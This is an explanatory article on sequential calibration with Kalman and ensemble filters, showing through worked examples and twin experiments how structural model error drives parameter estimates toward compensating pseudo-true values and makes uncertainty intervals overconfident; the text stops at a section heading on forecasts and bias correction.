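# Structural model error and parameter compensation in sequential calibration

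## Filters, parameters and errors in a model's form

Sequential calibration is the estimation of a model's parameters step by step, as new data arrive. Weather forecasters, epidemiologists and engineers use it to keep a running model close to the system it describes. The algorithm, called a filter, alternates between predicting the system's behavior and correcting the prediction with the latest observation. In its usual form, it assumes that the model's equations have the right form and that only some numbers in them are unknown, which is rarely true. When the equations leave out a process or describe one wrongly, the filter can often still bring the model close to the data by moving a parameter away from its real-world value. This shift, called parameter compensation, can leave a model that fits well but predicts badly once conditions change. The fault in the equations is called structural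 error, misspecification or model inadequacy, among other names.

Most of the literature on the problem comes from meteorology, engineering and statistics, where modellers know much of the underlying physics. Modellers of society have no comparable knowledge to build on. For example, researchers disagree even about which quantities affect which in models of how people might lose influence as AI replaces their participation.

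### The state-space model and the filter cycle

A container of hot water cooling in a room is enough to introduce the machinery. Under Newton's law of cooling, the water's temperature T falls at a rate proportional to the gap between T and the room's temperature T_a:

dT/dt = −k (T − T_a)

The temperature T is the state, the changing quantity that the model tracks. The number k is a parameter that governs how fast the state changes, and the law treats it as constant. It stands in for several physical properties, and *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) lists among them the object's thermal mass, its surface area and the conductivity of the object and its surroundings.

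A filter needs such a law in a form that allows for error. The standard form is a state-space model, which has two lines:

x(t) = M(x(t−1), θ) + η(t)

y(t) = H(x(t)) + ε(t)

The first line is the dynamics equation. M carries the state x from one observation time to the next, using the parameters θ, and η is process noise, a random error that accounts for imperfections in the dynamics. The second line is the observation equation, in which H converts the state into what the instrument should show and ε is the measurement error. For the water, M is Newton's law applied over five minutes, and H changes nothing because a thermometer shows the temperature directly. Modellers usually assume that both errors are independent and Gaussian with an average of zero. *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error* (Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues, 2018) calls these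 assumptions strong but convenient. The zero average deserves the most attention because it amounts to assuming that the model has no bias.

The Kalman filter, the classic algorithm for linear models with Gaussian errors, corrects a model's prediction with each new measurement. Suppose the model predicts 84.6 °C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and a thermometer whose error has a standard deviation of 1 degree reads 81 °C. The difference between observation and prediction, −3.6 degrees, is the innovation. The filter moves the prediction towards the observation by a fraction of this difference. That fraction, the gain, is here the forecast variance divided by the sum of the forecast and measurement variances, 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The corrected temperature is therefore 84.6 − 0.8 × 3.6, or about 81.7 °C, and the variance falls from 4 to 0.8. The model then starts from 81.7 °C to predict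 the next reading.

The filter's results depend heavily on two variances that the user supplies, one for process noise and one for measurement error. Tandeo and colleagues generated an artificial series in which both variances were 1, then reconstructed it with a Kalman smoother, a relative of the filter that also uses later observations. With the correct variances, the typical error was 0.71 and the 95% intervals contained the true state 95% of the time. With both variances set to a tenth of their true values, the estimates were the same, because the weighting depends only on the ratio of the two. But the intervals were far too narrow and contained the true state only 36% of the time.

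### Estimating parameters along with the state

The cycle above treated k as known. To estimate it as well, modellers append it to the state. This method is called state augmentation, and Tandeo and colleagues trace it to work by Schmidt in 1966. The augmented state of the water is the pair (T, k), so k needs its own dynamics equation. The usual choice is persistence, k(t) = k(t−1), so k changes only in the correction.

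Thermometers don't measure k directly, so the filter estimates it from its correlation with the forecast temperature. Forecasts with a larger k are colder, so when a reading is colder than the forecast, the filter both lowers T and raises k. *Two-state filtering for joint state-parameter estimation* (2014) describes this step as a linear regression of the parameter's correction on the state's. It works only if the parameter affects what the instruments record. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value, and some parameters are far from identifiable. Ruiz, Pulido and Miyoshi (2013), in *Estimating Model Parameters with Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation*, tried the method on a simplified model of the global atmosphere and left out two of the five adjustable parameters in its convection scheme because those two had so little effect on the state.

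Every informative correction reduces variance. During the next prediction, process noise restores some of the temperature's variance, but nothing is added for a constant parameter such as k, so the variance of k can only fall. If each reading carried the same amount of independent information about k, the standard deviation after a hundred readings would be one tenth of that after a single reading.

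The filter's stated uncertainty about a parameter keeps shrinking even when the model fits poorly. In the Kalman equations that Ruiz and colleagues set out, the variance after a correction depends on the forecast variance, the measurement variance and how the instruments relate to the state, but not on the observed value. A reading ten degrees away from the forecast therefore reduces the stated uncertainty at that step as much as a reading that agrees with it. After enough steps, the parameter hardly responds to new data. Practitioners counter this by inflating the parameter's variance or letting the parameter vary slightly over time. One common method, which *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models* (2025) takes from Liu and West, moves the candidate values slightly towards their mean and then adds a small random change to each, so that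 the overall spread stays the same. Tandeo and colleagues caution that such artificial dynamics are hard to tune and introduce a bias that is hard to quantify.

A filter for one container of water can store its variances explicitly. Weather models have between a billion and a trillion state variables, according to Harlim's *Model error in data assimilation* (2015), which is far too many to store a covariance for every pair. An ensemble Kalman filter uses a sample instead. It runs many copies of the model, each from a slightly different starting state and, if parameters are being estimated, with its own parameter values. The spread of the copies after each forecast estimates the uncertainty, and the filter uses the covariance between T and k across the copies to correct k. It then corrects every copy and repeats the cycle, usually every six hours in global forecasting. Ensembles, particularly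 small ones, tend to spread too little, so a narrow range can reflect the number of copies more than the information in the data.

Researchers cannot check an estimated parameter when its true value is unknown, so they test filters with twin experiments. They run a model with chosen parameters, add random errors to its output to make artificial observations, and see whether a filter that starts from other values recovers the chosen ones. Ruiz and colleagues did this for three convection parameters, using five months of simulated weather with observations every six hours. The filter's model differed from the one that produced the data only in those three parameters. They note that most tests of parameter estimation share this feature, which leaves open how the methods behave when a model also has other faults. Success in such an experiment shows that a filter can find the right parameter value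 when one exists.

### Structural error and its neighbours

Sometimes no parameter value makes a model fit closely, as measurements of cooling water show. *A New Perspective on Newton's Law of Cooling* (2018) gives temperatures taken every five minutes as boiling water cooled: 100, 81, 70, 61, 55, 51, 47 and 45 °C. It compares them with a curve from Newton's law that has a k of about 0.045 per minute and levels off at 23 °C, which implies a room at that temperature. The curve is 3.6 degrees too warm after five minutes and 5.9 degrees too cold after thirty-five. A larger k improves the fit to the early readings but worsens it for the late ones, and a smaller k does the reverse. Calculation from the readings shows that, with the start at 100 °C and the room at 23 °C, every possible k misses at least one reading by more than 4 degrees. Evaporation is a plausible reason, since it cools very hot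 water much faster than lukewarm water and its effect is not proportional to the temperature difference from the room, as Newton's law assumes.

A model has structural error, in the strict sense, if its output differs from reality for every value of its parameters. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, writes this condition as η(·, θ) ≠ ζ(·) for all θ, where η is the model and ζ the real system. Because noisy data require a comparison of distributions, Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023), in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, call a model misspecified if its simulated data, even at the best parameter value, have a different distribution from the data the real process generates.

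A forecast can also differ from the reading when the water obeys Newton's law perfectly. The initial condition may be wrong, for example if the model started at 100 °C and the water at 95. With k at 0.045 per minute, this error shrinks to about one degree after thirty-five minutes, whereas in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, a small initial error grows. Alternatively, the initial temperature may be right, but the modeller may have used a k of 0.03 when the real value is 0.045. The forecast then runs too warm at every step, but the error disappears entirely once the filter corrects k to 0.045. Harlim calls a wrong constant the simplest type of model error because its source is known.

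Random noise can't be corrected in this way. If a draught from an open door cools the water a little faster for a minute, even exact knowledge of the cooling law and of k would not have predicted it. A faulty measurement distorts only the record, as when the thermometer jitters by half a degree or reads two degrees high throughout. Classifications differ on the constant offset. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) treats a wrong observation equation as structural error, because an equation has the wrong form. In practice it helps to distinguish a bad thermometer from bad dynamics, because a second thermometer would reveal the offset but would not correct a model that leaves out evaporation.

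Sale and colleagues list a wrong functional form, a missing state variable and the wrong type of dynamics as errors in a model's dynamics. All three could occur in the model of the cooling water. Evaporation breaks the simple proportion in Newton's law. A cold mug that absorbs heat in the first minutes has its own temperature, which the model does not track, and a room that cools overnight is an outside influence that a model with a fixed T_a omits. These errors and wrong parameters tend to dominate at long horizons, while uncertainty about the starting state often dominates at short ones.

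Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, divides the total error of a prediction into structural, parametric and numerical parts, the last from the computer's approximate solution of the equations, and warns that the data may not be enough to separate them. The cooling record is an example. If the room temperature is treated as unknown along with k, a room at 40 °C and a k of 0.071 per minute reproduce all eight readings to within about one degree. The residuals give little sign of a problem, but the room was at 23 °C, and in the fitted model the water stops cooling at 40 °C, 17 degrees above its true final temperature. The error in the fitted room temperature compensates for whatever Newton's law leaves out. Structural error therefore depends on the conditions being compared, because some pair of values fits thirty-five minutes of cooling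 almost perfectly but no pair fits a whole afternoon as well.

### Physical and tuning parameters

A 40-degree estimate of the room temperature, T_a, is acceptable to someone who only wants to predict the temperature after twelve minutes, but not to someone who wants to know about the room. T_a is a physical parameter, a real quantity that a thermometer on the wall would measure. Tuning parameters have no such counterpart, and *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) describes their "true" values as whatever makes the model fit reality best. They are partly meant to compensate for faults elsewhere in the model.

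Climate models contain both kinds of parameter. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) gives two examples of physical parameters, climate sensitivity (roughly how much the planet warms for a given increase in carbon dioxide) and the rate at which the deep ocean takes up heat. Ruiz and colleagues mention the other kind, numerical diffusion coefficients, which arise from simplifying the physics and can't be measured directly. The cooling constant k falls in between. An engineer could work it out from the properties of the water and its container, but a k fitted to the readings also absorbs the effects of evaporation.

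How much the distinction matters depends on what the model is for. O'Hagan considers structural error easy enough to handle when the aim is to predict within the range of the data. One way is to add a discrepancy term, an unknown function that represents the gap between the model and reality. When the aim is to learn physical values or predict outside that range, O'Hagan regards structural error as "hugely important".

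Part of the appeal of a physical parameter is that its value should carry over from one situation to another. Wilkinson and Lanyon use the term "best-input approach" for assuming that a single value works under all conditions, usually because it corresponds to some physical constant. No single k fits the water data. With the room held at 23 °C, the first five minutes imply a k of 0.057 per minute and the last five a k of 0.017. The readings are in whole degrees, which makes the second figure less precise, but rounding cannot explain a difference that large.

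If a model's equations were right, the real value of a parameter would also be the value that brings the model closest to reality. Li and Xiong stress that in an imperfect model these two values may differ, and that the best-fitting value in a calibration with a discrepancy term may also differ from the real one. Statisticians use the term "pseudo-true value" for the value that a parameter estimate approaches as data accumulate when the model is wrong. Ruiz and colleagues go further and write that an imperfect model has "no true model parameters but only optimal parameters", where the optimum depends on how one measures error.

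Sometimes it is unclear what a parameter's true value would be. One of O'Hagan's examples is an object in a hot medium that is itself cooling down. The model has a parameter for exponential cooling, but the real cooling is not exponential, so nothing in the real system corresponds directly to that parameter. O'Hagan had to define a true value, 0.413, from the slope of the real curve at one chosen point, and another point could have given a different number. A filter tracking this object would still estimate the parameter, with a standard deviation that shrinks as readings come in, but it is unclear what the estimate would mean if no value is right.

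## The value a wrong model settles on

Even when no parameter value is right, the estimate usually converges to a definite limit, called the pseudo-true value. This value depends on the measure of distance between model and reality and on which data the calibration uses.

### The closest fit

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p₀(y) is the real probability density of an observation y, and p_θ(y) is its density under the model with parameter θ, the divergence is

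K(θ) = ∫ p₀(y) log[p₀(y) / p_θ(y)] dy

The pseudo-true value θ* is the θ that minimizes K(θ). The logarithm compares an observation's true probability with its probability under the model, and the integral averages this comparison over the observations that actually occur. K(θ) is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and positive otherwise, so for a misspecified model it is positive at every θ, including θ*.

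If the measurement errors are Gaussian with the same variance σ² in reality and in the model, the pseudo-true value is the estimate that least squares would give with unlimited data. Suppose the real average reading at setting x is ζ(x) and the model predicts f(x, θ). The divergence at that setting is then [ζ(x) − f(x, θ)]² / (2σ²), and its average over the settings in the data is smallest where the mean squared misfit is smallest.

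Bayesian calibration arrives at the same point. It starts from a prior distribution, which expresses what the modeller believes about θ beforehand, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data at each θ. Rescaling the product gives the posterior distribution. A Kalman filter does this calculation one observation at a time. To see why the posterior gathers at θ*, compare two candidate values, θ₁ and θ₂. Each new observation y multiplies the ratio of their posterior densities by p_θ₁(y)/p_θ₂(y). The logarithm of that factor is on average K(θ₂) − K(θ₁), so after n independent observations the ratio has changed by a factor of roughly

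exp(n[K(θ₂) − K(θ₁)])

If θ₁'s divergence is smaller by only 0.01, the factor is about 2.7 after a hundred observations and about 22,000 after a thousand. The calculation holds even if both values are wrong.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a general version of this result for independent observations, extending Berk (1966, 1970). Their theorem requires the prior to put enough probability near θ* and limits the model's complexity. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, describes exceptions in simulations where a mixture of the model's distributions is closer to reality than any single one, and the posterior gathers around the mixture instead of θ*.

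A model with a wrong assumption can still have a pseudo-true value, θ*, that equals the true parameter. In *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023) achieve this by replacing a complicated distribution with a Gaussian that has the wrong shape but the correct mean and covariance for every parameter value. Outside such special cases, θ* generally has no real-life interpretation, as Wu and Martin (2020) warn in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*.

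### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan devised an example small enough to work out by hand. A machine turns an amount of effort x into an amount of work y. Without losses it would deliver βx, where β is a physical parameter, the rate at which effort becomes work. Friction and other losses take a larger share as the effort rises, and the real output is

ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At very low effort the losses vanish, so the true β is 0.65, the slope of this curve at zero. The model is y = βx, a straight line through the origin.

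If the readings are spread evenly between x = a and x = b, the large-sample estimate minimises the integral of [ζ(x) − βx]² over that range. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β* = ∫ x ζ(x) dx / ∫ x² dx

The numerator is 0.65 times the integral of x²/(1 + 0.05x) from 0.1 to 4. The antiderivative is 10x² − 400x + 8000 ln(1 + 0.05x), which rises by 18.572 over that range. The denominator is 21.333, so the slope is 0.65 × 18.572/21.333, or about 0.566.

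The formula also shows why β* is too low. Because x ζ(x) equals x² times ζ(x)/x, β* is an average of the machine's actual efficiency, ζ(x)/x, weighted by x², so the highest efforts count most. The efficiency falls from 0.65 at zero effort to 0.54 at an effort of 4 and 0.50 at an effort of 6, so any average over positive efforts is below 0.65.

O'Hagan fitted the line to artificial data from three ranges of effort. The estimates of β are as follows, with posterior standard deviations in brackets:

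| Number of readings | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The limit for the middle range differs from the 0.566 above only in the last digit. With 91 readings from the middle range, the true value lies more than six standard deviations from the estimate, and with 91 from the highest range it lies seventeen away. The table's estimate of 0.656, from 31 readings at low effort, is nearly correct by luck. With 91 readings at low effort, the estimate was 0.611, which is further from the true value and closer to its limit of 0.605.

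A plot of the data would hardly show that the model is wrong. The standard deviations in the table imply measurement errors of about 0.25, while the best line for efforts between 0.1 and 4 stays within 0.1 of the real curve. O'Hagan remarks that even in this trivial model, seeing any curvature takes a lot of data. Readings at very low effort would bring the estimate closer to 0.65, since the limit for efforts between 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.638. But the output there is small compared with the noise, so matching the precision of the middle column would take about fifty times as many readings.

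The estimates from different ranges contradict one another. With 91 readings each, the lowest and highest ranges give slopes that differ by nearly four standard deviations. Wilkinson and Lanyon list such incompatible estimates, from separate datasets or from parts of one, among the common results of ignoring misspecification. A modeller with data from only one range cannot make this comparison.

Later studies found the same pattern in variants of the problem. *Physical Parameter Calibration* shows that a model can be right on average and still yield the wrong parameter. In its simplest example, reality is 3x + sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1, and the model is again a line through the origin. The sine wave averages to zero over this range, but it is positive in the first half and negative in the second, which lowers the slope of the best line from 3 to 2.522. For a falling ball, a model without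 air resistance gives a gravitational acceleration of 7.41 when the true value is 10.

Adding more kinds of measurement does not necessarily help either. *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (2025) simulated a ball dropped from a 60-metre tower and fitted a model that neglects drag. Adding further kinds of data, including acceleration, narrowed the posteriors but left them far from the true values. *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) returned to the simple machine with a true value of 10 and found that more measurements could not compensate for the wrong model.

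O'Hagan's "hot and cold" example, about an object in a cooling medium, has two parameters whose errors interact. The model for the object's temperature is θ₁t exp(−θ₂t), where θ₁ is the initial heating rate and θ₂ is the cooling parameter, whose true value is defined as 0.413. The real curve is 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5), which gives a true heating rate of 10. From 91 observations between times 0.1 and 1, the estimates (with standard deviations in parentheses) were 10.57 (0.11) for heating and 0.159 (0.049) for cooling. From 91 observations between times 0.4 and 4, the cooling parameter was almost right at 0.401 (0.033), but the heating rate was 12.77 (0.19), more than fourteen standard deviations too high, an error that checking only the cooling parameter would have missed.

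### What a 95% interval covers

By the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, the posterior for a correct model is approximately normal when there is enough data. It is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, and its variance matches the variance of that estimate across repeated samples. A 95% posterior interval therefore contains the true parameter value in about 95% of samples.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed what remains of this when the model is wrong. The posterior is still approximately normal and still has the maximum likelihood estimate at its centre, but two variances that used to agree can now differ:

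posterior variance = V⁻¹/n

sampling variance of the estimate = V⁻¹ J V⁻¹/n

V is the curvature of K(θ) at θ*, so the posterior is narrow when the divergence curves sharply. The score measures how strongly a single observation pulls the estimate up or down, and J is its variance. J equals V in a correct model, which reduces the second formula to the first. When the model is wrong, J depends on how the data actually vary, but the width of the posterior still depends only on V. Statisticians call the second formula the sandwich formula because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

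In their example, a model assumes that observations are normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, while the real variance is σ². The pseudo-true mean equals the real mean, but the 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If the real standard deviation is 2, the interval contains the mean in only 67% of samples, and if it is 10, in about 16%. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as necessary and almost always contains the mean.

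Dependence between observations has a similar effect, which matters for data that arrive in sequence. Suppose the model has the correct variance of 1 but treats the errors as independent, when each has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before. For a long record, the variance of the average is then (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 times what the model implies. The model's interval is therefore a third as wide as it should be, and it contains the real mean in about 49% of samples. The theorem in Koers and colleagues extends beyond independent observations, where posterior intervals can likewise be too narrow or too wide.

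Modellers can correct an interval's width by using the sandwich formula or by raising the likelihood to a power below one, so that each observation counts for less. Wu and Martin compared four ways of choosing that power. The method designed to make 95% intervals cover their target 95% of the time generally did best, although in some examples the misspecification was too severe for any of the four. The target in these tests was the pseudo-true value, θ*, so even a perfectly calibrated interval of this kind does not measure how far θ* lies from a physical quantity.

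In the simple machine, the line's misfit is small compared with the noise, so the posterior has almost exactly the right width for estimating β*. But its 95% interval becomes less likely to contain the physical β with every reading. For the lowest range of efforts, the limit is 0.605 and the standard deviation is 0.021 after 91 readings. In repeated experiments, the interval would contain the physical value, 0.65, about 43% of the time. With four times as many readings, the standard deviation would halve and the interval would contain 0.65 about 1% of the time.

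Disagreement between such intervals can be hard to interpret. Koers and colleagues took up the subject because of a case in cosmology, where different simplified analyses gave error bars for the expansion rate of the universe that did not overlap. Each error bar may accurately describe the sampling error of its own model. In that case the gap between them comes from the models, and collecting more data would narrow the error bars without closing the gap.

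### Observations that depend on the past

The convergence argument assumed independent observations, but a filter works with a series in which each state depends on the previous one. Douc and Moulines (2012) cover this case in *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Misspecified Hidden Markov Models*. A filter's state-space model is a type of hidden Markov model, and the theorem includes the linear Gaussian version used in the Kalman filter.

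For a single long series, the total divergence between model and reality generally grows without limit. Douc and Moulines therefore divide by the length of the record and replace K(θ) with the relative entropy rate, which is the long-run divergence per observation. They prove that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the parameter value that minimises this rate, or to the set of such values if there are several. A central step in the proof is showing that the influence of the filter's starting point decays exponentially, so a poor guess about the initial state does not affect the limit.

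*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives the Bayesian counterpart. If h(θ) is the divergence rate at θ and h_min is the smallest such rate, the posterior density at θ changes in the long run like exp(−n[h(θ) − h_min]), where n is the number of observations. Values with h(θ) above h_min therefore lose posterior density exponentially, even if no value of θ is correct.

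Shalizi's example is a random series of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. After an odd number of consecutive 1s, the next symbol must be another 1. After an even number, or after a 0, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Shalizi considers models with any finite memory, all of which are wrong, but the effect is clearest with the shortest memory, where the modelled probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. When the current symbol is 1, the true probability of another 1 is either 1 or 0.5, depending on whether the count is odd or even. The model does not distinguish these two cases, which are equally common, so its estimate converges to their average, the pseudo-true value ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

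Douc and Moulines assume that the observations are stationary and ergodic, meaning that their statistical behaviour does not change over time and that one long record is representative. Without that assumption, there may be no single value to converge to. If the operator of the simple machine works at efforts up to 2 one year and between 2 and 6 the next, the best slope falls from 0.605 to 0.529, though the machine has not changed. The theorem also concerns the exact likelihood, which the ensemble filters used in large applications only approximate.

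### What a forecaster needs

A forecaster might reply that the pseudo-true value is all anyone needs. Few people care about β for its own sake, and θ* is by definition the value at which the model best matches the data. The mathematics supports this up to a point. As Douc and Moulines note, the log-likelihood of a series is a sum of one-step forecasts:

log p_θ(y₁, …, y_n) = Σ log p_θ(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1})

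Each term in the log-likelihood is the log of the probability density the model assigned to an observation just before it arrived. Maximising the likelihood therefore selects the parameter value whose one-step forecasts had the best average log score on the record.

The physical value can forecast worse than the fitted value, even outside the range of the data, because putting a correct parameter into a wrong equation removes the compensation and leaves the structural error. At an effort of 6, the simple machine delivers 3.0 units of work. The line fitted to efforts up to 2 has a slope of 0.605 and predicts 3.63, while a line with the true slope of 0.65 predicts 3.9.

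However, the best value for one-step forecasts may not be best for longer ones. In the record of cooling water, with the room at 23 °C, the k that best predicts each reading from the one five minutes earlier is 0.044 per minute. Starting from 100 °C, this k gives 39.4 °C after thirty-five minutes, but the water was at 45 °C. A k of 0.036 would have given the right temperature at that point but worse forecasts at the start. Each horizon has a different pseudo-true value, and a filter that corrects itself every few minutes finds the one for short horizons.

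In the hot and cold example, a forecaster would probably want to know when the object is hottest and how hot it gets. The model calibrated on observations up to time 1 predicts a peak temperature of 19.42 at time 5.00. The real peak is 12.17 at time 2.24, so both forecasts are off by more than four of their standard deviations. Observations between times 0.4 and 4 include the peak and give much better estimates, 11.85 at time 2.52. But the standard deviations also shrink, to 0.04 for the time and 0.08 for the temperature, so the errors are still seven and four standard deviations.

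Prediction bands have the same weakness as parameter intervals. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) shows that when calibration ignores model error, these bands narrow as data accumulate until they no longer reflect the model's mismatch with the data. For the simple machine at an effort of 4, the best line from the middle range is 0.1 too high. The standard deviation of the fitted line at that point is about 0.05 with 91 readings and would be about 0.005 with 9,100. A band for a single new reading would be much wider because it also includes the measurement error of 0.25, so forecasts of individual readings can pass every check while the forecast of average output is almost certainly wrong.

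Wu and Martin note that a forecaster who averages over the posterior can predict better than one who uses the single value θ*, much as a combination of several wrong models can outperform the best of them.

The objection is weakest when someone intends to change the system. Suppose an engineer eliminates the friction and other losses in the simple machine, so that at an effort of 4 it delivers 2.6 units of work instead of 2.17. The line with a slope of 0.566 still predicts 2.26, which was a good forecast before the change but is now 13% too low. The physical value of 0.65 would have given a worse forecast before the change, but it is now exactly right.

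## How a filter moves a parameter to cover a missing process

The simple machine's slope came from fitting all the readings at once. A filter corrects its parameters one reading at a time, and the arithmetic of a single correction shows how compensation arises.

### One correction

When an observation y arrives, the filter changes a parameter θ by a multiple of the innovation:

new θ = old θ + K_θ (y − ŷ)

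K_θ = Cov(θ, ŷ) / [Var(ŷ) + R]

Here ŷ is the predicted observation and R is the variance of the measurement error. The multiple K_θ is the parameter's gain, which is the covariance between the parameter and the predicted observation divided by the variance that the filter predicts for the innovation. The correction also lowers the variance of θ by K_θ times that covariance.

Suppose a quantity x follows the rule

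x′ = 0.9x + 1

where x′ is its next value. The model leaves out the constant inflow of 1 and assumes x′ = ax. The filter starts with the correct value of a, 0.9, and a variance of 0.01. It treats the current x as known to be 5. An instrument with an error variance of 0.25 then gives a reading of 5.5, which happens to be exactly right.

The model predicts 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the innovation is 1. Since the prediction is 5a, its variance is 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 and its covariance with a is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. The gain is therefore 0.05/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.1. The filter moves a from its correct value of 0.9 to 1.0 and halves its variance to 0.005.

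The reading was perfectly accurate, but it moved the estimate of *a* further from the true value and reduced its stated uncertainty. The formula does not account for why the prediction was too low. If there had been no inflow and the true value of *a* had been 1.1, the reading would also have been 5.5, and the same correction would have moved the estimate toward the true value.

The filter also corrects the state at the same moment, from 4.5 to 5.0. How the innovation divides between state and parameter depends on how uncertain each is. If the current x had a variance of 1, the gain for a would drop to about 0.04, and the filter would move a only to 0.94 and the new state to about 5.3. Compensation would be slower, but the inflow is missing at every step, so later innovations would also tend to be positive and the small corrections would add up.

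### Which errors a parameter can absorb

At x = 5, raising a by 0.2 has the same effect as adding the inflow, so a single reading cannot distinguish them. With several measured quantities, the resemblance is usually only partial. Let d be the list of amounts by which the predictions fall short because of the missing process, and let s be the list of changes in those predictions when the parameter rises by one unit. If each quantity is expressed in units of its own measurement error and there is little prior information about the parameter, the best-fitting shift is

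Δθ = (s · d) / (s · s)

The shift removes a share of the squared error equal to the squared cosine of the angle between s and d. It removes all of the error if the missing process has the same pattern of effects as the parameter, and the parameter doesn't move if the two patterns are at right angles.

When a parameter's effect only partly resembles that of the missing process, adjusting the parameter can make some predictions worse. Suppose a one-unit increase in a parameter raises predicted temperature and predicted rainfall by one unit each, so s = (1, 1). A missing process makes predicted temperature two units too low and doesn't affect rainfall, so d = (2, 0). The best shift, Δθ = 1, halves the temperature error but makes the rainfall prediction, which was correct, one unit too high. The total squared error falls from 4 to 2, so the fit improves by the usual measure.

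*A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a climate model that matches observed temperature better by making its precipitation less accurate. Each adjustable parameter changes the model's output in its own pattern, and the filter can absorb any error that is a combination of these patterns. Models with many adjustable parameters can therefore hide more kinds of structural error.

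### Three adjustable parameters and nine fixed errors

*Parameter Estimation Using Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation in the Presence of Model Error* (Ruiz and Pulido, 2015) describes a twin experiment in which the filter could correct only part of the error in its model. Ruiz and Pulido used SPEEDY, a simplified global atmospheric model with seven vertical levels. A six-month run with the standard parameters served as reality. They altered twelve parameters in the filter's model, which control vertical diffusion, condensation, deep convection and the exchange of heat and momentum with land and sea.

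The filter could adjust only the three convection parameters. The other nine parameters had wrong values, which is not structural error in the strict sense because the equations were correct. But no setting of the convection parameters could remove the effects of those wrong values, so the filter was in the same position as if the equations had been wrong.

The artificial observations came every six hours from 1,152 randomly chosen locations and covered temperature, wind, moisture and surface pressure. The filter ran 50 copies of the model. With all twelve parameters altered, the corrected state, which forecasters call the analysis, had more than three times the error it had with the perfect model.

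The filter's estimates, averaged over time, were as follows:

| Convection parameter | True value | Altered value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of convective adjustment (TRCNV) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Humidity threshold near the surface (RHBL) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Maximum mixing of outside air into clouds (ENTMAX) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.80 |

All three estimates are further from the truth than the altered values were. The TRCNV estimate is the same as its starting value, 0.50, so the filter may not have moved it. Ruiz and Pulido checked this by starting all three parameters at 0.2, then at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The estimates ended up at nearly the same values each time, although convergence could take 300 corrections, or 75 days.

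They then held the convection parameters constant at the true values, the altered values or the averaged estimates. The analysis error was almost the same with the true values as with the altered ones, but it was 6.7% lower than in either of those runs with the averaged estimates. Correcting the convection parameters alone gained almost nothing because the nine other errors remained, whereas the averaged estimates, though wrong, seem to have cancelled some of those errors. Ruiz and Pulido explain this by the geometry described above, in which errors from other processes can have a component in the direction in which the convection parameters change the model.

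Two further runs ruled out other explanations for the improvement. Varying the parameters between copies makes them drift further apart, which can itself help a filter, but the analysis hardly changed when Ruiz and Pulido gave the copies the same spread of parameters around the altered values. The improvement didn't depend on parameters following the weather either, because the fixed averages did as well as estimates that varied from one correction to the next. Ruiz and Pulido attribute most of that variation to noise. Some noise is unavoidable with 50 copies, because two unrelated quantities typically show a chance correlation of about 0.14.

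The 6.7% gain came on top of the benefit from artificially widening the ensemble, which all of these runs did partly with random samples of the actual difference between the flawed model and the perfect one. Real forecasters have no such samples, so the experiment does not show how large the gain would be in practice.

#### The cost to moisture

Parameter estimation reduced the systematic errors in wind most at middle and upper levels, and those in temperature most at upper levels, but the errors in moisture grew. At the lowest level, the flawed model was too dry by 0.43 grams of water per kilogram of air without parameter estimation and by 0.47 with it.

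This surprised Ruiz and Pulido, who had expected better convection parameters to improve low-level moisture because convection acts on it directly. They explain that the estimated values strengthen convection. A larger TRCNV makes the scheme act faster and a smaller RHBL draws the air near the surface towards a lower humidity, so together they dry that air. The rest of the atmosphere improved because the model now represented convection less accurately.

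Ruiz and Pulido then used only moisture observations from below the 700 hPa level, roughly the lowest three kilometres, to correct the parameters, while still using all the observations to correct the state. Low-level moisture improved, but moisture higher up and every other variable got worse. The parameters also repeatedly took values with no physical meaning. The model and its nine fixed errors had not changed, so the difference came entirely from the choice of observations.

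#### Forecasts and bias correction

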